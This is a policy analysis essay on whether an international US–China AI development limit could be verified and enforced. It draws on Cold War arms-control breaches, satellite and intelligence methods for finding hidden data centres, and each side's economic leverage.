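Newer work has not settled the matter. *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, by Dothan, Kovac and Spruk, argues that democracies comply with international law when dealing with one another but are much less likely to do so with autocracies. It measures compliance by how governments voted on 188 United Nations resolutions about violations of international law between 1946 and 2023. This is a weak measure because a government can condemn another country's invasion and still break its own treaties. The compliance score also includes how far a country's institutions differ from the violator's, so it is hard to use as evidence about the effect of institutions.

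Schmid writes in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* that nobody has systematically investigated whether autocracies comply less than democracies. Schmid's planned experiment would present 2,000 senior officials in ten countries with invented treaties and ask them about compliance. The answers should show what the officials would prefer, but a general or a head of state might overrule them.

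### Promises that cost little

All these studies are hard to interpret because governments choose which agreements to sign, and they tend to sign the ones they already meant to keep. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare these governments to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Counting the mistakes would not show whether rehearsals matter.

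Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it makes a country depart from what it would otherwise have done. Several famous arms agreements were shallow. The first American–Soviet limit on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, signed in 1979, left room for the two countries' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Both countries could comply and still do much of what they had planned.

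Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of higher tariffs is enough to hold both to a 5% cut, but larger cuts take more punishment to enforce. Even a threat to end cooperation for good can't support a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers depend on the example's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to an AI limit. Both countries would probably have an excellent record of complying with a cap set above any training run that companies were planning. A cap that made them give up something important would need much more enforcement, and their record under the looser cap would be a poor guide to whether either would keep it.

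The same problem led to a dispute about Simmons's results. She estimated that a country that had accepted Article VIII had a 69% chance of restricting payments, against 87% for an otherwise identical country that had not. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the question with a method intended to account for hidden reasons for signing. She concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied with a different method and still found an effect.

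Open and closed states are also hard to compare because they don't always make the same kinds of promises. When democracies ally with one another, they more often promise only to consult in a crisis, which is easier than promising to fight. Part of their good record may come from making careful promises. That is a good reason to trust a democracy that signs an agreement, but it is weaker evidence of what the democracy would do if a promise became unexpectedly hard to keep, as an AI limit easily could.

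### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The critics' strongest example is Soviet conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet government helped write the treaty and then expanded the work it prohibited. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. At its height in the 1980s, the whole programme, including military laboratories, employed perhaps 60,000 people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and prepared factories to produce some of them by the tonne if war came.

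In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government publicly questioned this in March 1980, but some respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Russia let Meselson's team investigate in 1992 and 1993, and they disproved it by showing that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

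The outbreak revealed a suspicious laboratory, but Western governments learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. By his account, the programme was roughly ten times as large as Western intelligence had believed. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in more detail under the name Ken Alibek.

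American officials voiced suspicions from 1980 and formally accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1984, so the R Street Institute goes too far when it writes that the complying countries never saw the Soviet breach coming. But the officials could not prove much, and the convention did not provide for inspections. It allowed a country to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even after Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments at first pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992, though the US State Department has continued to accuse Russia of having one.

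This case strongly supports the critics. The Soviet Union, a closed state, employed tens of thousands of people in a forbidden programme, and no journalist or court inside the country exposed it, even after a large anthrax leak. It is much less clear that the Soviet Union gained from cheating. The weapons didn't change the balance of power, which rested on nuclear arms, and the government never used them against the West. A secret lead in AI might be far more useful than these weapons were.

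The case also suggests that openness may not quickly convince a rival. Alibekov later wrote that he had assumed the United States was running a secret programme. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991, more than 20 years after Nixon had ended the American programme. American newspapers and congressional hearings had apparently not persuaded him, though he was a senior Soviet official whose work gave him reason to follow the subject. Chinese officials could be just as slow to believe that the United States was keeping to an AI limit.

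### A radar and a missile

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was far easier to find, because it was a building many storeys high. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide a defence of the interior. In 1983, American satellites photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, pointing across Siberia. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space. It later emerged that they had chosen the site largely because building in the far north would have cost more.

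The United States made the accusation public in January 1984. In 1987 the Soviet government let members of Congress visit the site, and in 1989 it agreed to take the radar down. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then told the Soviet legislature that the radar had been an open violation. It never operated. However, the admission came six years after the satellite photographs, and under a leader who badly wanted better relations with the West.

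Russia's breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended worse. By the American account, Russia secretly developed a land-based missile, the 9M729, that could fly farther than the permitted 500 km, and ran the tests in a way that disguised its purpose. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired it less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as permitted, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly a forbidden distance.

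American officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation, and by early 2017 it was deploying the missile. Years of complaints and some sanctions did not change its policy, and the treaty ended in 2019 with the missile still in service. The United States did eventually detect the violation, but nothing it was willing to do in response hurt Russia more than giving up the missile would have.

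### The nuclear test moratorium

From November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held no announced nuclear tests while they negotiated a treaty, though no binding agreement prevented them from testing. President Dwight Eisenhower said in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but would give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless Western countries did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

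On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been getting ready while diplomats were negotiating. The United States carried out a small underground test within about two weeks, but it wasn't ready to resume a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

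President John F. Kennedy drew a lesson from this in a televised address on 2 March 1962. He argued that in a free society "we cannot keep topflight scientists concentrating on the preparation of an experiment" that might never take place. He said his administration had thoroughly studied keeping laboratories on alert indefinitely in case another country broke an agreement, and had found it impossible.

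Both countries could observe a limit faithfully while one stayed much readier for breakout, a rapid move past the limit before the other side can respond. American researchers could leave a paused laboratory for better work elsewhere, while a Chinese ministry could put more pressure on its researchers to stay. This asymmetry differs from the one Dodge and Hochberg describe. It doesn't require a breach, so better detection would not remove it.

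Later history makes Kennedy's argument look overstated, because it shows that a democracy can pay people to stay ready. When the Senate considered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1963, Kennedy agreed to the military's conditions that the government fund strong weapons laboratories and keep the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The government maintained that readiness into the 1970s. Since its last nuclear explosion, in 1992, the United States has kept thousands of weapons scientists employed on simulations and other experiments. Even during the earlier moratorium, Los Alamos had stayed in practice with 35 secret experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. Eisenhower did not count these experiments as tests.

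Readiness would probably be easier to maintain in AI. If a company paused its largest training runs, its engineers could keep improving and selling existing models, using many of the same skills and chips. A long ban on automated AI research might reduce their readiness more, because it would prohibit the work they would most need to practise.

### Germany and Japan between the wars

Dodge and Hochberg compare how China is expected to behave with how Germany behaved after the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty, which the victors of the First World War imposed in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks and military aircraft. Germany broke these terms throughout the interwar years, but for much of that time it was a democracy with a combative press.

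The German army secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925 and later tested tanks near Kazan. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed part of this cooperation, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in parliament. The government fell the next day, but the training continued until 1933. In 1929 the magazine Die Weltbühne hinted at secret work on military aircraft. A court sentenced its editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for revealing military secrets.

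The Nazi dictatorship was more open about its breaches. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would reintroduce conscription. Three months later Britain agreed to let Germany build a navy up to 35% the size of Britain's, far more than Versailles permitted. When German troops openly entered the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, France and Britain did not force them out. The case is better evidence of weak enforcement than of the secrecy of dictatorships. Much of the hidden cheating happened under an elected government, and German journalists and politicians exposed it but could not stop it. Versailles was also imposed on Germany and hated by most Germans, so it is a doubtful guide to a treaty that both sides have chosen.

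Japan's departure from the naval treaties was public too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and was lawfully free of the treaty at the end of 1936. The R Street Institute warns about this kind of open exit.

Japan also cheated while it was still a member. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that its violations were systematic and often secret, and that the United States failed to detect most of them. American politicians were reluctant to respond even to the violations they knew about or suspected. The American aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga also exceeded their limit of 33,000 tons, at nearly 36,000 tons each, and the US Navy relied on a disputed clause to justify the difference. The Italian cruiser Gorizia exceeded its declared weight by about 20%,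 which the British discovered when it needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936.

Even a measure as simple as tonnage was hard to check, because navies could not weigh each other's warships. A limit on computing operations might also be hard to check if inspectors could not enter the data centre.

### Regime type or verification?

Moscow's treaty record offers a rough way to separate the effect of a closed political system from the effect of verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The most heavily weighted criteria were how many ways of checking an agreement provides and how much access inspectors get. The score also reflects whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for national technical means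 (a state's own satellites and other remote collection) got less weight. The scores cover only what each treaty provides for and don't measure compliance.

| Agreement | Verification score | Moscow's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Ran a vast secret programme |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Destroyed its banned missiles by 1991, later built a new one |
| START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 | Met the limits by 2001, with disputes over some inspections |

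The Soviet Union was a closed state when it signed all three agreements, so a closed political system can't explain why it treated them so differently. Differences in verification explain this better. The INF breach supports that explanation, because the treaty's high score reflects on-site inspections that ended in 2001, as its text provided, and the United States believes that Russia developed the forbidden missile after that.

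This is still thin evidence. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and signed both of the heavily verified treaties. A different leader might have accepted fewer inspectors and cheated more. If so, the inspections were a sign of good intentions, not the cause of good behaviour. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since both superpowers had reason to demand thorough checks and were able to. Missiles are also easier to count than microbes. With three treaties and at least four possible explanations, nobody can say how much each contributed.

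Other agreements further weaken the connection between an agreement's score and whether countries keep it. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, slightly less than the Biological Weapons Convention, but its members have largely kept Antarctica free of military activity, probably because few of them wanted to fight there. The United States was the first country to abandon the Iran nuclear deal, which has one of the highest scores, at 48.82.

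The critics can make a stronger comparison between members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which all had the same obligation and almost no verification. The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale, while nobody has found anything remotely similar in the United States or Britain, as we would expect if open states comply better. But the American government had already given up its biological weapons before the convention, having concluded that a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. The convention therefore required the United States to give up little that it still wanted, but as it turned out, it required much more of the Soviet Union. An AI limit would require both the United States and China to give up a lot. The nuclear test moratorium came closer to requiring an open state to forgo something it badly wanted without inspections, and it lasted less than three years.

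## Can intelligence collection reveal breaches in a closed state?

American officials could learn of a Chinese breach from satellites, intercepted messages or a spy, even if China's courts and press never exposed it. Supporters of an agreement can therefore accept most of what critics say about those institutions and still deny that China could cheat safely. Both sides can cite the Soviet record. American satellites photographed the radar near Krasnoyarsk while it was still under construction, but Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme roughly tenfold until Vladimir Pasechnik defected. A secret AI programme would share features with both. Its building full of hot machinery would be hard to hide, but whether it breached the agreement would depend only on the software running inside.

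### Buildings, heat and power

Satellite photographs work best on big construction projects. In 2021 American researchers searching commercial images found about 120 missile silos that China was building in the desert near Yumen, and others soon found a second field near Hami. China had announced neither. Large data centres also have recognizable parts, such as rows of backup generators, electrical substations and cooling towers topped with big fans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Photographs can also expose false claims about data centres. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a new site were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations.

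The Federation of American Scientists is much less confident about finding a data centre whose location nobody knows, because the halls can look like any other large industrial building. Heat might help identify one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that chips running day and night keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures, whereas many factories cool down after a shift. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat in patches 3.5 metres across, though the federation lists its use on data centres as a subject for future research. Even a perfect heat map would show only that machines were running, not whether they were carrying out a forbidden training run or serving a million chatbot users.

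A cheating government could also spread its chips across small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone would notice it on a power grid. Twenty such sites working together might match one with 100,000 chips, though less efficiently. More efficient algorithms also reduce how many chips a given model needs, so the sites worth finding get smaller every year. Scher and Thiergart therefore think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for buildings, but it requires cooperation from the country under suspicion.

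A hidden site is easiest to detect during construction. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined an extreme case in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They calculated that currents would usually disperse the heat from a cluster of 100,000 chips on the seabed before a satellite could detect it. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but the microphones would probably have to be inside the country's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make a similar hum. Laying the power cable, however, would require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships worldwide, and satellites can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would find it much easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking factory than the seabed.

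Intelligence agencies have found an underground site before it began operating. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. They had been watching it for years, and it did not begin enriching uranium until more than two years after the announcement.

### What outsiders learned about Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI, an American research group, published an estimate of the computing power at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) explain how the group made the estimate without secret sources.

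The researchers started with commercial satellite images of the campus, which has three zones. The three-storey buildings in all of them are nearly identical, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers. AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average ones, so the northern buildings probably hold few AI chips. That left four apparently finished buildings. From the type, size and number of their cooling units, the researchers estimated that these buildings could shed enough heat to run 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

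They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured ghosting around the fans indicated that the blades were turning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), three of the four buildings started operating between June 2025 and August 2026. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in late December, based partly on a local government announcement that a completion filing had gone through around 23 September. This estimate allows three months to install the servers.

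No image showed the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their types and numbers from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. They also assumed that the racks were about 76% full, the rate reported for the wider Horinger development zone, and used Huawei's disclosures about the chips' performance. They put the total capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

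Epoch's work is impressive, and governments with better satellites could presumably narrow the range. But Huawei was operating openly. Officials had held a ceremony when construction began, and Huawei's own documents described the servers. If the company had secretly filled the operating buildings with smuggled H100s, the buildings would have looked the same from above. Based on the consumption figure from Teague and colleagues, the buildings' estimated 170 megawatts would power about 113,000 H100s, which would provide 40% more computing than Epoch estimated.

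The range would also matter a lot under a cap on training runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the cap were 3 × 10^26 operations and the chips achieved 30% of their rated speed. If the whole campus worked on one model, it would reach the cap in about 72 days on Epoch's central estimate, but it could take anywhere from 42 to 163 days. The study offers no evidence about what Huawei or its customers are computing there.

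### Records, intercepts and people

Commercial records can fill some of the gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a hidden facility. Some sales are also visible online. CNAS (2025), a defence think tank in Washington, found 132 listings for export-controlled AI chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. But smugglers have relabelled shipments as tea or toys, and a sale seldom reveals where a chip ended up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the national total from such data, but concludes that the American government cannot tell from that total how China uses its chips.

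Beijing can also close its records. In 2023 Chinese providers restricted foreigners' access to company registers and a large academic database. Horinger's completion filing might not have been public if the building had mattered to a treaty dispute.

Intercepted messages could show intent, which photographs cannot. In 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers in Shenzhen and copied executives' emails. Similar access during an AI agreement might reveal an executive ordering a forbidden training run, or a ministry telling the executive to order it. But Huawei has had more than a decade to learn from that report, and a secret laboratory could keep its work on a network with no outside connection.

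Published research reveals more about what Chinese laboratories can do than about what they are hiding. Chinese companies release many of their best models for public download and testing. Even so, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Secrecy did not cause the surprise, since DeepSeek had publicly released a preview two months earlier. If leading researchers stopped publishing, that might be a clue to secret work, as it was for Georgy Flyorov in 1942, but companies also stop publishing to protect their profits.

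A person inside the programme could reveal far more. By 2005, American analysts had noticed a large building in the Syrian desert but could not work out its purpose. In 2007 they obtained photographs taken inside it, which showed a nearly finished nuclear reactor. An engineer in a Chinese laboratory could say what was being trained in a data centre and who had approved it. A defector could do the same, but nobody can plan when one will come forward. China also makes it harder for AI researchers to leave. The Information, an American news site, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's owner was holding some employees' passports.

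A government can lose such sources quickly, as the CIA did in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the agency's informants between late 2010 and the end of 2012. American investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had exposed the informants or China had broken into the system the agency used to communicate with them. A former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, later received 19 years in prison for conspiring to give China secrets, but prosecutors did not publicly link him to the deaths.

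The CIA has been trying to rebuild its network of sources in China. William Burns, then its director, said in 2023 that it had made progress. In October 2024 the agency published instructions in Mandarin for contacting it safely, and in May 2025 it released two videos inviting Communist Party officials to become informants. In February 2026 it released another aimed at military officers, weeks after Beijing announced an investigation of one of its most senior generals. The advertising suggests that the CIA wants more sources than it has, though it may also hope to make Chinese officials suspect one another. Nobody outside the two governments knows how many people have responded.

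AI may make human sources more valuable and harder to meet. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood analysts with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. It adds that counterintelligence services might use AI to predict where an intelligence officer will meet a source.

### China has the easier job

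Chinese officials can legally learn a great deal about American laboratories from securities filings, lawsuits, building permits, research papers and newspapers whose reporters have sources inside the companies. When xAI installed gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, local opponents could use photographs taken from a plane hired for the purpose. The photographs showed 35 turbines at a site with permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and xAI began removing the extra ones after complaints. Residents of Inner Mongolia would be very unlikely to hire a plane to photograph a Huawei site.

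China spies as well. Lohn told a congressional commission that China buys data from commercial vendors, intercepts data in transit and could collect more through the cars and drones its companies sell. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found attackers could steal or monitor models at the top American data centres. AI Frontiers says American intelligence is at a serious disadvantage because China can watch its own people with fewer legal restraints.

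The imbalance is smaller than it looks in two respects. American companies keep their strongest models closed, while anyone can download and inspect many Chinese ones. Most of what China can read also concerns commercial work, so if the American government moved a project into a classified laboratory, Chinese officials would have to spy on it too.

Still, some people conclude that formal verification benefits the open state more. If both countries admitted inspectors on equal terms, the United States would learn things it can now get only by spying, and some of what China learned would already be public. But China can make the same calculation, and it might refuse inspections or demand something in return. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's planes photograph their territory, Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as a way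 to spy. The Soviet Union could already buy good maps of America, so it had less to gain. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute on their own, which would leave Washington less dependent on Chinese consent.

### Adding up weak signals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares the available methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. Suppose satellite images, purchase records and electricity data each have a 30% chance of revealing a particular breach. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

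1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

This would be enough to change the outcome in the earlier compliance example, where the closed state stopped cheating once the chance of detection and response exceeded 50%.

But the three may not be independent. A company could declare the forbidden data centre as an ordinary cloud-computing business, which would explain the building, the purchases and the electricity all at once. Imagine that this cover story works half the time, and that when it works it defeats every channel. For each channel still to catch 30% of breaches overall, it must catch 60% when the story fails. The combined chance is then

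0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 47%

which is no longer enough. Adding more channels of the same kind could never raise it above 50%, because the cover story would fool all of them whenever it worked. In the worst case, where the channels always succeed or fail together, three are no better than one and the chance is 30%. An informant who knows what the computers are doing would help much more than another satellite, since a cover story meant for outsiders would not fool someone on the inside.

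India hid its preparations for its nuclear tests in May 1998. Crews at the desert test site worked mostly at night and put equipment back by morning, so satellite images looked normal. Very few officials knew of the plan, so there was little to intercept. American intelligence gave no warning of the tests, even though India was a democracy with a lively press.

The chances of detecting a breach will also change with technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between tools for hiding a nuclear programme and tools for detecting one, and finds that uneven progress could make the outcome increasingly uncertain. AI could likewise help both sides under an AI limit. Intelligence agencies might find more buildings with better image analysis, and a state breaking the limit might use better planning software to produce more convincing cover stories.

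### From knowing to acting

In 1995 American officials showed the Indian government satellite evidence that it was preparing a nuclear test. India called the test off, but it also learned what the satellites could see, which helped it hide later preparations. An American president who learned of a secret Chinese training run would face the same tradeoff. Publishing an intercepted message or an agent's report might persuade allies, but China could then close the channel or find the agent. Keeping the evidence secret would protect the source but let China deny the run.

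Washington might also know what had happened without knowing who was responsible, as in the 1996 dispute over ring magnets that a Chinese state company had sold to Pakistan. These doubts weaken deterrence even when a breach is detected. If the United States responded to only three-quarters of the breaches it found, the 66% chance above would fall to about 49%, and the closed state in the example would cheat again.

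False alarms are a separate danger. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Relying on any single signal makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose each of the three independent channels also raises a false alarm 5% of the time when China is complying, and American officials initially put the chance that China is cheating at one in five.

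| Officials act when | Chance of catching a breach | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any channel raises an alarm | 66% | 14% | 54% |
| At least two channels do | 22% | 0.7% | 88% |

Acting on any alarm would be only slightly better than tossing a coin. Waiting for two alarms would make an accusation much more reliable but miss nearly four in five breaches. If the treaty allows on-site inspections, officials could investigate a single alarm before deciding whether to punish anyone.

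Sources that appear to agree can also mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies reported that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim relied almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Three other sources had seemed to support him, but one was a known fabricator. If Washington accused China of a breach without showing its evidence, China would cite Iraq.

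Agencies also have to find evidence before China benefits from cheating. AI Frontiers warns that AI may advance in sudden bursts, faster than agencies can collect and check information. At Horinger, 42 days might be too short even for officials who suspected something from the start. Missing one forbidden run would matter less if that run gained China little, and a long secret programme would give agencies more chances to detect it.

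The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is fairly optimistic about the time available. In July 2026 it published a plan for joint American and Chinese control of AI chips, summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group thinks the two countries could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. This assumes far more access than spying alone could provide. A comment under the group's post *additional research for plan a* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is about 18 times what Epoch found at Horinger, but it does not account for the chance that the diversion would be discovered later.

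The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. They would worry much more about such projects if the agreement began when AI was already doing most AI research, because a hidden laboratory could then make faster progress with the chips it had.

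## Could mutual leverage keep both sides to a deal?

Detecting a Chinese breach would deter the next one only if China expected to suffer for it. A government that faces no independent courts or newspapers may still keep a promise if another country can punish it severely enough for breaking it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argued before the September talks that a deal would need mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. In the earlier compliance example, doubling the penalty for a detected breach made the closed state comply.

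### What the United States could withhold

America's main leverage is compute. McGuire estimated in May that China would produce about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American companies. Chinese developers therefore depend heavily on American chips, which they buy, rent abroad or get from smugglers.

The United States and its allies also control the machines that make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and it has never delivered one to China. China's older machines still need spare parts and servicing. But the United States would need Dutch and Japanese help to use this leverage fully.

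Chinese companies could legally rent large numbers of Nvidia chips in other countries until a rule restricting this took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate for Horinger. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

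The Chinese company Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but one of those people said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

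Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. The American lead in models is therefore also leverage, but private companies hold most of it. A government that wanted to reward China for complying could not simply order OpenAI to let Chinese companies distill its models.

### What China could withhold

China's best-known leverage is rare earths. It controls roughly 70% of the world's supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), and an even larger share of the refining. After China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, a shortage of magnets closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week in May.

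Losing access to cheap components can be just as disruptive. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and Honda had to cut production in North America.

China can also stop buying American goods. American farmers lost billions of dollars in soybean sales during the 2025 trade dispute, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. But after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he announced Chinese orders for 200 Boeing jets, The Washington Times reported. China Focus reports that Intel, Qualcomm and two other American chip companies have earned more in China than in the United States, which gives them a reason to lobby against controls.

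China's leverage would probably work faster than America's. Chips already in China would keep running for years after a ban on new sales, and Moonshot's delays would build up over months, but a factory that relies on Chinese magnets would stop as soon as its stock ran out. If both sides started punishing each other on the same day, American voters might feel the effects before Chinese laboratories did.

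### Pressure first, or a bargain first

McGuire sees three ways to change China's attitude to an AI agreement. The United States could loosen its chip controls and hope that China behaves well once it catches up. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change attitudes, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did among American and Soviet leaders. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle American chips or make their own with American technology. He considers only the third option responsible.

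He estimated in May that the United States was eight months ahead and that much tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He would keep talking to China about safety in the meantime but refuse to discuss export controls. He thinks a lead that long would make China accept limits and keep to them for fear of reprisal.

The new rule is a large step toward what McGuire wants, though perhaps not large enough. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. Estimates vary with the measure used, but nine months is well short of the gap McGuire wants.

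In October, Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, proposed a different use of the same power. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they want the United States to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. They summarize the deal in their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing". The United States would give up slowing China down unilaterally, and in return both countries would slow down together. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had already argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress.

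Such a bargain needs a promise as well as a threat. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat deters only if the other side also believes it will be safe if it complies. China would have to believe that the United States would throttle its AI industry if it refused and leave it alone if it agreed. Chinese leaders have reason to doubt that promise. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China.

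The type of limit also matters. If both countries agreed to improve their models at the same slow rate, the American lead would last as long as the agreement did. A fixed ceiling on capability would instead let China draw level with the United States once both reached it. If Goldstein and Salib are right about second place, China could accept a ceiling much more easily than a shared rate. McGuire would probably dislike the ceiling because he expects China to use equally good models against American interests.

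China Focus, a student essay, borrows a useful test from the political scientist William Norris. Economic pressure works when the target needs the goods more than the sender needs the trade, when the target cannot buy them elsewhere, and when the demand is small enough for it to accept. On this account, no amount of economic pain will make a state give up something it considers essential to its survival. A state might therefore accept a temporary, mutual slowdown, but it would almost certainly not accept permanent inferiority.

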